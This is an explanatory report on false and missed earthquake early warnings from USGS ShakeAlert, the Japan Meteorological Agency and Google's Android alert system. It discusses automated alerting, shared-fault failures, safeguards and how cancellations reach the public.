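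But WEA reaches people who have never installed an app. The State of California's *California Earthquake Early Warning* reports over 4 million MyShake downloads, in a region where ShakeAlert serves more than 50 million people.

### Software checks in place of a reviewer

"The Shake Alert system is fully automated," its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). Staff are on watch around the clock, but they examine the data after an alert has gone out, so they can correct the public record but not stop phones from sounding.

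The reason is that places with the strongest shaking get little warning. In the magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale, California, in 2022, places where shaking reached intensity 8 had 0 to 12 seconds of warning, and McGuire and colleagues expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on.

Software therefore has to do the checking. The most basic safeguard is EPIC's requirement that at least four stations trigger. McGuire told FOX 10 Phoenix that the sensors are about 20 km apart, so a passing lorry or a building site should not be able to set off an alert alone. The software also tries to reject bursts of local noise and waves from distant earthquakes. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, waves from a deep magnitude 6.7 earthquake off Alaska crossed northern California in May 2015, and USGS's automatic systems mistook them for several local earthquakes,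 including one of magnitude 5.1. The systems published these false events online and sent notifications of them, and the duty seismologist took up to 15 minutes to cancel them.

Version 3 added a safeguard called the Alert Pause. For up to five seconds after the first alert, warnings can go no farther than 100 km from the estimated source. The software alerts people close to the epicentre immediately and gathers more data before alerting anyone farther away. When a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first estimate was 6.4. Five seconds later the estimate had fallen to 5.5, and the pause had prevented an unnecessary WEA message to Sacramento.

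People do have control before an earthquake, when they test changes to the software. Engineers replay recordings of past earthquakes through four to eight copies of the proposed software, then run it on live data for at least two weeks (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026, *Earthquake Early Warning Testing*). One score that McGuire and colleagues describe is the share of strongly shaken places that would get at least ten seconds' notice. A second score penalises alerts to places that hardly shake, because a program could otherwise score well by alerting everyone.

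### The alert of 4 December

ShakeAlert's (2025) automatic summary of the event times the first message at 8:07:09am, while the USGS cancellation, reproduced by 2 News Nevada (2025), gives 8:06am. The software placed the epicentre 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada. Its magnitude estimate stayed at 5.9 throughout, and the final message still relied on only five stations.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January, explains what went wrong at each of the five stations. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned. At the fourth, the seismometer malfunctioned. The fifth was in an urban area and picked up local noise, which is common at such sites but rarely strong enough to matter. USGS concluded that ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient in this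 case".

Early accounts focused more on a single station. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Graff that a faulty power system at one site had played a role. Angie Lux, a ShakeAlert scientist at Berkeley, said the malfunctioning station had caused data transmission problems, and that the system should have discarded the bad data. A power fault at one site could have caused the communications failure that affected three, but this is a guess, because the January statement does not mention power.

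The alerts went out through WEA, MyShake and phone operating systems. WEA covers areas with a predicted intensity of at least 4, which included Carson City, Reno and South Lake Tahoe. Sacramento, with a predicted intensity of 3, should not have received a WEA alert. Phones nevertheless sounded in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles from the supposed epicentre, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. Those alerts probably came through MyShake, which has a lower threshold. Phan (2025), in *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada*, reports that many people in Northern California received theirs from the app. Residents of Lyon County, Nevada, also got an alert, although ShakeAlert does not yet officially cover their state.

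The staff on watch checked the data, decided the alert was false and had the event removed from USGS web pages. USGS then announced on X that it had cancelled the alerts and that there had been no earthquake. One person wrote on social media that MyShake had woken her and that the earthquake was no longer listed when she looked again. USGS was still waiting for phone companies to report how many people had received the alert.

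A person could have stopped the Bay Area part of this alert without endangering anyone. S waves would take less than seven seconds to travel from the supposed epicentre to Carson City, which is too little time for a check. They would take about 83 seconds to reach the Bay Area, about 290 km away. Even with 16 seconds for detection and ten for delivery, someone would have had almost a minute to look at the data.

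Raising the right alert threshold would have spared the Bay Area the false warning without needing a human reviewer. McGuire and colleagues found that USGS could raise the minimum magnitude to about 5.5 without harming performance in large earthquakes, but the false earthquake, at magnitude 5.9, would still have exceeded it. Raising MyShake's minimum intensity from 3 to 4 would have been more effective here, and the researchers found that warning times drop sharply only when that threshold rises from 4 to 5.

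### How a shared fault defeats agreement among stations

Requiring several stations to agree works well when stations fail independently, but poorly when one fault affects several stations at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Take some invented figures. Suppose that in any ten-second period, a station has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false trigger. If stations fail independently, the chance that four particular stations do so in the same period is

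(1/10,000)⁴ = 1 in 10,000,000,000,000,000

Now suppose that three of the four share a communications link, and that a fault in the link has a one in a million chance of producing false triggers at all three. Only one unrelated false trigger is then needed to reach the minimum of four:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10,000,000,000

The false alert has become a million times more likely, even though the link is 100 times more reliable than any station. Raising the minimum to five stations would reduce both figures but not change their ratio. On 4 December the software counted five stations, but they represented only three separate malfunctions.

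One remedy would be to count communications routes instead of stations. The five Nevada readings would then have counted as three at most, one short of the minimum. But this would delay alerts for real earthquakes in areas where many stations share a route. In December 2024, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 39 miles east of Carson City. ShakeAlert (2024) records that the first message came 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began and about two seconds before the S wave reached the city, not allowing for delivery time. If the software had waited for one more independent station, the city might well have had no warning.

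The software could also check which stations had recorded nothing. A real magnitude 5.9 earthquake shakes every working station nearby, and more stations contribute to the estimate as the waves spread. The final message for the 2024 earthquake used 31 stations, compared with five for the false earthquake. The Alert Pause gives the software five seconds to detect such a difference, but McGuire and colleagues describe it as a way to correct the size of an earthquake, and the false earthquake's estimated size never changed. Using the pause to check whether an earthquake exists would not delay alerts to people near the epicentre, since those have already gone out. However, the check would require data on which stations were working, because a broken link can also make a station appear to have recorded nothing.

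Having several algorithms gives less protection than it seems to, because EPIC and FinDer both depend on the seismic network and the same bad data can cause errors in both. GFAST-PGD has a largely separate communications system, which helped in the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of 2019, when seismic data arrived late but satellite-positioning data did not. However, GFAST-PGD starts only after a seismic algorithm has detected something, and it cannot block an alert.

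A milder sign of trouble had appeared a year earlier, during the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false trigger at one station became part of EPIC's early solution and, by luck, helped keep the estimated location accurate. The paper lists the handling of such triggers among the problems the earthquake revealed.

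### Questions from Congress and changes since

In a letter dated 10 December, five Democratic members of Congress from California asked the director of USGS why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards check unusual readings before an alert goes out, how USGS was working with local emergency managers, and what criteria trigger public alerts (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). The January statement answers the first question in outline. It acknowledges that the safeguards failed but does not identify them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the proposed repairs will be enough.

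California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the false alert drew attention to the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. The Department of the Interior, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause "was purely technical". The published faults do not show who is right. Power supplies and seismometers also break in well-funded networks, but a network with fewer maintenance staff may take longer to find and repair the faults.

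As a quick fix, operators first disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert temporarily, which removed a source of false alerts but also reduced the system's ability to detect real earthquakes in the area. In January USGS said it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. It does not appear to have since published a final account of the failure or confirmed that the changes are in use.

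Ordinary testing may not prove that a repair works. ShakeAlert had been sending public alerts for just over six years before this failure. If such a combination of faults occurs once in six years, a two-week trial on live data has less than a 1 per cent chance of including one. Replaying the data from 4 December would test the repair more directly, and engineers could also simulate failures of other shared links.

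More stations in Nevada would also help, because the software could require more agreement among stations without waiting as long, provided they do not all depend on the same link. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program* describes a $300,000 agreement with USGS to plan the system's extension to the whole state. The plan will go to Congress with a request for construction money in the 2028 fiscal year.

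### The record of correct, missed and false alerts

Lux, Smith and colleagues examined the 95 events between October 2019 and September 2023 for which ShakeAlert's estimated magnitude reached at least 4.5. Real earthquakes caused 94 of them. Seven events counted as "false" under ShakeAlert's internal rules because no catalogued earthquake matched them within 100 km and 30 seconds, but six of the seven were real earthquakes that the system had mislocated.

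That leaves one event for which there was no earthquake, more than two years before the Nevada alert. Yet Lux told Graff that December 2025 was the first time the system had mistakenly sent a warning. The most likely explanation is that the earlier event did not trigger a public alert. The Congressional Research Service counts 41 public alerts over the same period, so more than half of the 95 events produced none.

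Missed earthquakes have been more common. The Congressional Research Service counts 12, of which the system mislocated seven and underestimated five. If all 12 should have produced public alerts, ShakeAlert missed more than a fifth of the earthquakes it should have warned about. Lux, Smith and colleagues instead count three earthquakes missed because of very large location errors and four for which the system produced no solution. Both reports place many of the failures at the edges of the network, where there are few stations. A stricter rule on agreement, meant to prevent a type of error that has reached the public once, would probably cause more of these failures.

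ShakeAlert's performance in large earthquakes has improved. During the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake, when Los Angeles County was testing public alerts, no site with a recorded intensity of 7 or more could have received a usable warning, even if alerts had arrived instantly. In the 2024 Cape Mendocino earthquake, the system delivered about five million alerts, and the longest possible warning times before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds.

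Some false alarms that people associate with ShakeAlert had other causes. In October 2023 MyShake woke users at 3.19am for a drill planned for 10.19am, because of a time zone mix-up. In March 2026 USGS's automatic earthquake listing showed several phantom earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 in California, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). They set off no loud phone alarms, and all were below the magnitude 4.5 that a public ShakeAlert warning requires.

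## Japan: the magnitude 9.9 warning of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, phones from Hokkaido to central Japan sounded a warning of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands, which run from Hokkaido to Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. Unlike the false alert in Nevada ten months earlier, the warning followed a real earthquake, but one with a magnitude of 6.9, so far away that hardly anyone in Japan could feel it. The Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes, the first time it had withdrawn a public earthquake warning.

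### How the software decides to warn

*What is earthquake early warning?*, a guidebook, describes two ways the agency's software predicts shaking. The older method uses P waves to estimate an earthquake's location and size, then calculates how strongly each area will shake. The data come from about 690 of the agency's own instruments and about 970 run by a national research institute, some of them on the seabed.

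The newer method, PLUM, dates from 2018 and predicts shaking without locating the earthquake. It assumes that places near an intensity meter will shake about as strongly as the meter is already recording. This gives less notice, but a distant earthquake is unlikely to cause a false prediction, because PLUM predicts strong shaking only near places where it has already begun. The agency merges the two methods' predictions into one. In October, the older method still set off a warning, although PLUM had no strong shaking to work from.

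The software revises its prediction as more data arrive. The agency's *Contents of the earthquake early warnings* (2026) lists the successive reports for the magnitude 7.7 earthquake off northern Japan on 20 April 2026. The first came 5.3 seconds after detection, with an estimated magnitude of 4.7 and a predicted intensity of about 2. Half a second later the estimated magnitude was 5.4, and by the sixth report, at 11 seconds, it was 6.2.

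Most of these reports are "forecasts", which go to specialist users such as app providers. The public gets a "warning" only when at least two stations have recorded the earthquake and the software predicts an intensity of "lower 5" or higher. Japan's intensity scale runs from 0 to 7, with levels 5 and 6 each split into lower and upper. At lower 5, many people feel they need to hold on to something, and objects fall from shelves. Since February 2023 the software has also issued a warning when it predicts strong long-period shaking, the slow swaying that affects tall buildings.

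Japanese law puts predicted intensities of lower 6 and above in a higher class, the "emergency warning". The agency does not tell the public which class a warning belongs to, because it cannot yet predict such strong shaking reliably enough or separate the classes quickly enough. In October, people therefore got the same kind of alarm for a predicted intensity of 7 as they would have for a lower 5.

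No one approves a warning before it goes out, and there would rarely be time to do so. On 28 July 2026, the software issued a warning 3.8 seconds after detecting a magnitude 7.1 earthquake that struck Kumamoto with shaking of up to intensity 7.

### Delivery and message format

The agency's messages go to phone companies, broadcasters, railways and local governments. Five mobile brands deliver them by cell broadcast. All five brands use the same buzzer for earthquake warnings, which differs from the sound on television and radio (Akinai, 2026, *Earthquake warning fails to reach Docomo phones*). Many towns also have outdoor loudspeakers, which a national system called J-Alert can switch on automatically. In a J-Alert test in August 2026, 158 of Japan's 1,741 municipalities did not take part, and the message failed to reach residents in five others.

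The agency writes its messages in its own XML format, which its *Guide to XML messages on earthquakes and volcanoes* (2021) explains. CAP does not appear to be used in the domestic chain, but the two formats have much in common. Like CAP, the Japanese format has a field that separates real messages from drills and tests, and another that marks a message as a new issue, a correction or a cancellation. The main drawback of a national format is that a foreign service that collects CAP alerts needs a converter for Japanese ones.

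CAP would not have prevented the false warning, because a CAP message about a magnitude 9.9 earthquake can be perfectly valid.

### The warning and its cancellation

The earthquake struck near Kamchatka at about 12.38pm, at a depth of about 160 km, and its first waves took roughly two minutes to reach Japan. At 12.40pm the software issued a warning for a region stretching from Hokkaido to Chubu, in central Japan. According to the agency's *On the earthquake early warning issued at 12:40 on 16 October 2026* (2026), the software had placed the source in the Kuril Islands and overestimated the magnitude at 9.9. It predicted a maximum intensity of 7, the top of the scale, but the highest intensity recorded at any station was 1, in Hakodate.

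CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026) reports that millions of phones sounded. In the Tokyo ward of Nerima, loudspeakers announced a major earthquake. In a blog post from that afternoon, *Magnitude 9.9 earthquake early warning for the Kuril Islands*, Akiyama (2026) describes then opening a public website of real-time readings from seismometers across Japan. A red circle was spreading from the Kurils, and the software had reached its 36th report, but the stations showed nothing like the shaking it predicted.

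The agency cancelled the warning at 12.48pm. By then many people had guessed that a cyberattack was responsible. At a press conference at 2pm the agency ruled this out, apologised, and attributed the error to how the system had processed its data.

### How a magnitude of 6.9 became 9.9

Three units on the magnitude scale correspond to 1,000 times the ground motion and about 32,000 times the energy. The agency explained the error in stages, and in its second release, which TECH+'s *Agency explains the cancelled warning in a second release* (2026) summarises, it gave two causes. The software had applied a magnitude formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan to one very far away. It had also used one source location to calculate the magnitude and another to predict the shaking, although the two should always be the same.

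A seismometer records only the motion that reaches it. To work out how large an earthquake was at its source, software has to add back what the waves lost on the way, so it needs to know the distance. A simplified formula, with invented coefficients and distances in kilometres, shows the effect:

magnitude = log₁₀(ground motion) + log₁₀(distance) + 0.002 × distance + constant

The distance appears twice because waves weaken as they spread out and because rock absorbs some of their energy in every kilometre. If the software assumes that the source of a recorded motion is 700 km away, the two distance terms add up to 4.2. If it assumes 1,600 km, they add up to 6.4, and the estimated magnitude rises by 2.2 although the recording is the same.

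Seismologists fit such formulas to earthquakes at moderate distances, where they work well. Waves from much farther away travel through deeper rock, which absorbs less energy, so a domestic formula adds back energy that the waves never lost. The software made this worse by placing the source farther from Japan than it was, Li and Chen report from the agency's evening briefing (*Agency holds second press conference on the magnitude 9.9 error*, 2026).

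An exaggerated magnitude does not necessarily cause a false warning. If the software predicts shaking from the same distant source, it subtracts the distance terms it added to calculate the magnitude, and much of the error cancels out. This is a good reason to require one location for both calculations. In the simplified formula, calculating the magnitude from 1,600 km and the shaking from 700 km would make the predicted motion about 140 times too strong. On 16 October the software calculated the magnitude from a source farther away than the Kamchatka earthquake, then predicted the shaking for an earthquake of that size in the Kurils.

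After an exaggerated warning in July 2020, the agency had decided to exclude any station more than 700 km from the source when calculating magnitude. At 10.40pm on 16 October it announced that this safeguard had not been working. Staff had put in an emergency fix at about 9.30pm and confirmed that, with the fix, the Kamchatka earthquake would not have set off a warning.

News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that human error during a system update had let distant sources back into the calculation. A separate programming defect had made the system use two locations. On 17 November the agency announced that it had corrected both problems.

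A safeguard like the 700 km rule can stop working without anyone noticing. The stations that matter are usually close to the earthquake, so the software behaves the same with or without the rule until a large, distant earthquake occurs. The surest way to catch such a failure is to replay the July 2020 recordings after every update and check that no warning results. On the evening of 16 October, the agency ran much the same test with that day's data, and it took hours at most.

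### Eight minutes with a false warning

Japan's system is formally close to having a human on the loop, but the people who took cover at 12.40pm acted on the alert within seconds.

Staff almost immediately had good reasons to doubt the warning. The estimated magnitude was higher than any in history, and the seismometers were quiet when they should not have been. Akiyama noticed that the warning had arrived about three and a half minutes after the origin time it gave. In that time S waves travel about 840 km, far enough to reach Hokkaido from about two-thirds of the Kuril chain. If the earthquake had been real, northern Japan would probably have been shaking violently before the phones sounded.

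Umebayashi (2026), in *Agency denies "cyberattack" over cancelled earthquake warning*, reports that the agency cancelled the warning after judging the prediction clearly excessive. It is unclear when staff reached this judgement, but someone on the tsunami side had probably rejected the estimate several minutes before the cancellation. The agency aims to issue tsunami warnings within three minutes, and a magnitude 9.9 earthquake at sea would have called for the largest in its history, yet it issued none. The public saw only a delay. Li and Chen (2026), in *Japan Meteorological Agency apologises for mistaken earthquake warning*, write that the agency was slow to publish a location and magnitude after the warning.

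Staff had reasonable grounds for taking a few minutes to cancel the warning. Cancelling a true warning could get people killed, because they would leave shelter just as the shaking arrived. A real earthquake had also occurred, and slight shaking had reached Hakodate, so staff could not assume that an instrument had failed. They also had no experience of cancelling a public warning. They had cancelled forecasts, most recently on 7 March 2026, but forecasts reach far fewer people.

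Still, staff needed much less than eight minutes to tell that the warning was false. S waves travel more than 1,900 km in that time, enough to cross the whole warned region from almost anywhere in the Kurils, so staff waited until nearly all the shaking should have been over. An agreed rule could shorten the wait. For example, the duty officer could cancel the warning if the stations nearest the supposed source have recorded nothing by a set time after the S waves should have reached them.

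Software could apply the same test before warning distant areas. Tokyo is more than 1,000 km from the nearest of the Kuril Islands, so S waves would have needed over four minutes to arrive. Given the origin time that Akiyama saw, the software had at least 40 seconds to check whether Hokkaido was shaking before it warned Tokyo. ShakeAlert's Alert Pause uses a similar delay for distant places. The margin would be smaller for a real earthquake of this size, because the fault would break for many hundreds of kilometres and part of it could be much closer to Tokyo than where the rupture began. But the earthquake would also shake Hokkaido so hard that the check would take only moments.

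### Stopped trains

The warning also stopped trains. Central Japan Railway's earthquake protection system cut power between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi on the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line from Tokyo to Osaka, according to Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026). The trains brake automatically when they lose power. Service resumed in both directions at 12.55pm, 15 minutes after the warning and seven minutes after the cancellation.

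Automatic braking makes sense even if it sometimes responds to a false warning. A train at full speed needs well over a minute to stop, so a few seconds of human checking could leave it travelling fast when the ground moves. An unnecessary stop causes a delay and a slow restart, while a derailment at high speed could kill hundreds of people. The cancellation could not undo the stop, and restarting took another seven minutes because staff have to be confident that the line is safe.

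### A cancellation that sounds like an alarm

Many phones sounded twice, first for the warning and then for the cancellation. People posted that both sounds had startled them (J-CAST News, *Docomo phones got no earthquake warning*, 2026). Akiyama's iPhone played a soft chime for the cancellation, but other phones repeated the original alarm. *Japan in panic over "magnitude 9.9" warning, cancelled after eight minutes* (Kim, 2026) reports that the agency sent the cancellation as another emergency earthquake alert, and that some people asked for future cancellations to be silent.

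A cancellation needs a sound that nobody could confuse with an order to take cover. If it arrives silently, someone crouching under a table with a phone in a pocket has no reason to look at it, and may stay there or start evacuating. People respond to the shared buzzer without stopping to read, which makes it useful in a warning but harmful in a cancellation, because a person who hears it again will reasonably assume that a second earthquake is coming.

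The agency's format already provides the information needed to solve this, because it marks cancellations with their own code, as CAP does with "Cancel". Each phone company's equipment has to pass that code on, and each phone has to be programmed to play a different sound when it receives it. The variation between phones on 16 October suggests that nobody had settled this for the whole chain, probably because the agency had never needed to cancel a warning in 19 years of issuing them to the public.

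Warnings on other channels are harder to correct. The prime minister's office posted the warning on X, where it had about 4.69 million views by 1.25pm. Akiyama checked the account at that time and found no cancellation. Kim reports that X and Yahoo's search became hard to use as people rushed to find out what was happening, so the phone alert may have been the only correction some of them could receive. A cancellation should therefore say plainly that no strong shaking is coming, so that people don't have to look up the details.

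### The phones that stayed silent

Customers of NTT Docomo, Japan's largest mobile operator, received no warning. One man told J-CAST News that he was having lunch with two colleagues when their phones sounded and his did not. Docomo said it had received data in a partly different format from usual, which its system could not process. Internal affairs minister Fujii repeated this explanation on 20 October. The company said it had never before failed to deliver an earthquake warning.

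In this case the fault spared people a false alarm. Fujioka (2026), in *The earthquake warning that only Docomo could not deliver*, notes that if the warning had been correct, the failure could have made people slower to take shelter. Docomo's customers would not have known they had missed a warning, because the network does not store cell broadcasts for later delivery. Ketai Watch's *Docomo fixes cause of missing earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the company finished repairing its system at 7.04pm on 17 October. Fujii said the ministry would urge the other operators to prevent the same problem.

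A shared standard would only partly protect against this type of failure. CAP also allows optional fields and unusual values, and a receiver that has only processed routine messages may reject a rare but valid one. Rare messages are likely to describe the worst disasters. Operators could find such faults in advance by testing their systems with extreme examples, such as the highest possible magnitude and a warning that covers half the country.

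### Earlier errors

The agency's software had made serious mistakes before October 2026:

| Date | Software's estimate | What had happened | Who was alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2016 | Magnitude 9.1 in Tokyo Bay | Noise at one seismometer | App users, through a forecast for specialists |
| 30 July 2020 | Magnitude too high | Earthquake near the remote island of Torishima | The public |
| 18 August 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 for several seconds | Magnitude 4.6 off central Japan | Forecast users |
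| 8 June 2026 | Magnitude 5.4, later 5.7, in northern Japan | Magnitude 8.2 near the Philippines | Forecast users |

The 2016 error has little in common with the one in October. The 2016 forecast came from a single seismometer, and the public warning rule requires two. The agency cancelled it after 15 seconds, so quickly that the cancellation was probably automatic, triggered when no other station confirmed the reading.

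The 2025 error came from a safeguard that backfired. The agency's *On the processing of the warning for the Enshu-nada earthquake of 18 August 2025* (2025) explains that two seabed stations each had one instrument for velocity and another for acceleration. When the velocity readings went outside their permitted range, the software distrusted both instruments and held their last values constant for several seconds. It then calculated how far the ground had moved by integrating the acceleration twice. Under a constant acceleration *a*, this distance grows with the square of time:

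distance = ½ × *a* × time²

An acceleration of only 1 cm per second squared, held for four seconds, gives a movement of 8 cm, which is very large for a magnitude 4.6 earthquake. The agency corrected the permitted range and began using the two stations again a week later. Like the October error, this one came from how software processed a real earthquake, but the repair concerned only these seabed stations.

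The June 2026 error looks much closer to the October one. The agency's *Notice on distributed data* (2026) states that the software detected shaking from the Philippine earthquake seven minutes after it occurred and attributed the shaking to a source in northern Miyagi. No earthquake in Japan had produced even intensity 1 at the time. The predicted intensity was 4, one level too low for a public warning. The agency promised to look for better ways to identify distant earthquakes, but another caused a far worse error four months later.

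Yet the June error would probably not have exposed the broken safeguard. The software had placed that earthquake inside Japan, so it would not have excluded stations for being more than 700 km away. In October it identified the earthquake as distant but then miscalculated its size. The June error did show that the handling of distant earthquakes needed attention, and a thorough review might have included a test of the 2020 repair.

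The clearest precedent was the 2020 warning. Human oversight had helped the agency understand the fault and design a sensible remedy, but it had not stopped the agency from later disabling that remedy by accident.

### The record since 2007

The agency issued warnings for 298 earthquakes and forecasts for 17,485 between October 2007 and March 2024, according to its *Review of earthquake early warnings issued from April 2023 to March 2024* (2024). Warnings averaged about 18 a year, but 108 of the 298 came in the two fiscal years from April 2010 to March 2012, which include the great earthquake of March 2011 and its aftershocks.

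The May to August editions of the agency's *Earthquake early warnings provided* (2026) list 11 warnings. In nine cases the shaking reached at least lower 5, the threshold for a warning, and in the other two it reached 4, one level below. The median time from detection to warning was 6.6 seconds. Over the same four months, the software failed to warn of three earthquakes that reached lower 5, each time because it had predicted a 4.

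By this measure, the software warned of nine of the 12 earthquakes that met the public threshold on the intensity scale, and sent no badly exaggerated warnings. Its largest error was for a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Iwate on 25 June, when it predicted lower 5 and the shaking reached upper 6, three levels higher.

A stricter threshold would mean fewer exaggerated warnings but more missed ones. The agency's fixes avoid this trade-off. Excluding stations more than 700 km from the source and using one location throughout does not delay a warning for an earthquake beneath Japan.

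## Google's phone network and Sichuan's private alerts: warnings from outside government

Public agencies sent the false warnings in Nevada and Japan, but most people who can now receive an earthquake warning depend on a private company. Google sends its own alerts to Android phones in nearly 100 countries. In the Chinese province of Sichuan, the Institute of Care-life, a laboratory, sends alerts to its own users. Both send their alerts fully automatically, and no alerting authority issues them.

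### How phones detect an earthquake

Almost every smartphone contains an accelerometer, the motion sensor used to rotate its screen. When a stationary Android phone detects movement that could be a P wave, it sends a signal and its approximate location to Google's server. The server combines signals from many phones to confirm that an earthquake is under way and estimate its location and magnitude (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*).

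A signal from one phone is weak evidence of an earthquake, because someone may have bumped the table. Thunder is harder to rule out, since it can shake many phones across a wide area. Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, reports that the software compares the pattern in which phones trigger with how seismic waves spread. Thunder takes about 30 seconds to travel 10 km, while a P wave takes less than two.

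Google began with two levels of alert, both for earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5. "Be Aware" goes to places with a predicted intensity of 3 or 4 and follows the phone's volume and Do Not Disturb settings. "Take Action", for intensity 5 and above, overrides those settings, fills the screen and plays a loud alarm. Google's *Android early earthquake warnings* now lists a third level between them, "Be Ready", for intensity 4 in a significant earthquake, which may also override Do Not Disturb.

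In California, Oregon and Washington, Android relays ShakeAlert's warnings instead. In Japan, Mexico, eastern China and parts of Indonesia, Google's system has detected earthquakes without sending alerts, according to a map that Physics World reproduces.

### The first three years

Allen and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the system's results in *Science* in July 2025, covering 98 countries from 2021 to 2024. Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones* reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them. Timmer's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025) reports that only three of about 1,300 events that triggered alerts were false, two of them caused by thunderstorms.

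That is an excellent false-alert rate, but it says nothing about real earthquakes that the system badly underestimated.

More than 1.5 million people answered a survey attached to the alerts, and 85 per cent found the alerts "very helpful". Among people who felt no shaking, the figure was still 79 per cent. Only 36 per cent of respondents said the alert came before the shaking, while 28 per cent said it came during the shaking and 23 per cent afterwards. The survey reached only people who had received an alert, so it excluded anyone the system had missed.

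### Underestimated earthquakes in Türkiye

When the magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye at 4.17am on 6 February 2023, Google's system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. The software uses magnitude to predict how far strong shaking will spread, so it targeted Take Action alerts at a tiny area. It sent only 469, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning.

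About half a million people got a Be Aware alert, which would not have woken someone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb. For the second large earthquake that day, the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and almost four million Be Aware alerts.

According to The Decoder, two of the causes were noisy phone data and vibrations from the weaker alerts, which confused the detection software. A phone network is prone to the second problem because each phone is both sensor and alarm. Google says it has since fixed these faults.

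*Earthquake Network*, an app that people install voluntarily, also uses phones as sensors. It gave up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the same earthquake, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*.

Google's researchers later changed their algorithm and replayed the first earthquake. The replay generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. The new algorithm reached a magnitude estimate of 7.4 after 24 seconds, by which time S waves would have travelled about 84 km. Anyone closer than that would have needed an alert based on an earlier, lower estimate. The researchers already knew the earthquake's magnitude when they changed the algorithm, so later earthquakes are a fairer test.

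On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that Google's Android system detected it in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. Phones had an advantage over the official network because 560 of them triggered within 30 km of the epicentre, an area with only two seismic stations. The researchers calculate that 90 per cent of the people in the shaken area could have received a correct and timely alert if they had a working Android phone.

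That figure is for Be Aware alerts. About eight million people experienced intensity 5 or more, the level meant to trigger a Take Action alert. Only 117,000 of them, about 1 per cent, could have received that alert, and it would have come 7 to 18 seconds after the stronger shaking began. The final magnitude estimate of 6.04 was only slightly too low, but that was enough to make the Take Action area too small. Most of the eight million had already received a Be Aware alert, which was useful at 12.49 in the afternoon but would have been much less useful at 4.17 in the morning.

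### A false earthquake off Brazil

At about 2.20am on 14 February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of an earthquake 55 km off the coast at Ubatuba, with a magnitude of 5.5 according to Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*. Brazil's seismographic network recorded no earthquake. Its coordinator, Sergio Fontes, said the network can detect tremors below magnitude 2 and suggested that Google had not calibrated its system properly for Brazil, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025).

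Google apologised and switched off its alerts in Brazil. It said only that the system had detected phone signals near the coast, which does not explain why so many phones triggered.

False alerts are a bigger problem in places with few earthquakes, even if the software works equally well everywhere. In Türkiye, Google sent alerts for 203 earthquakes between June 2021 and September 2025, or about 48 a year. If the software also produced one false alert per country every ten years, about one in 480 alerts in Türkiye would be false. In a country where an earthquake warrants an alert only once in 20 years, two out of three alerts would be false.

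One remedy is to require stronger evidence before sending alerts in such countries. For example, the server could first check the nearest official seismometers. A real P wave from under the sea would reach instruments on the coast at about the same time as phones there, so the check would add little delay where a station was close by and its data arrived immediately.

### Venezuela, June 2026

Two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, a magnitude 7.2 followed about 39 seconds later by a magnitude 7.5, and killed more than 2,000 people. According to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026), phones in Google's network detected the first P waves within three seconds, and the first alerts went out six seconds later. The system alerted 11.4 million people and sent nearly 1.4 million Take Action alerts.

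This was a large improvement on the 469 in Türkiye, although the software still had trouble estimating magnitude. It treated the two earthquakes as one event. Screenshots in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) show an alert with an estimated magnitude of 6.2 for a user about 212 miles from the epicentre. S waves take more than a minute and a half to travel that far, so this user still got a useful warning despite the low estimate.

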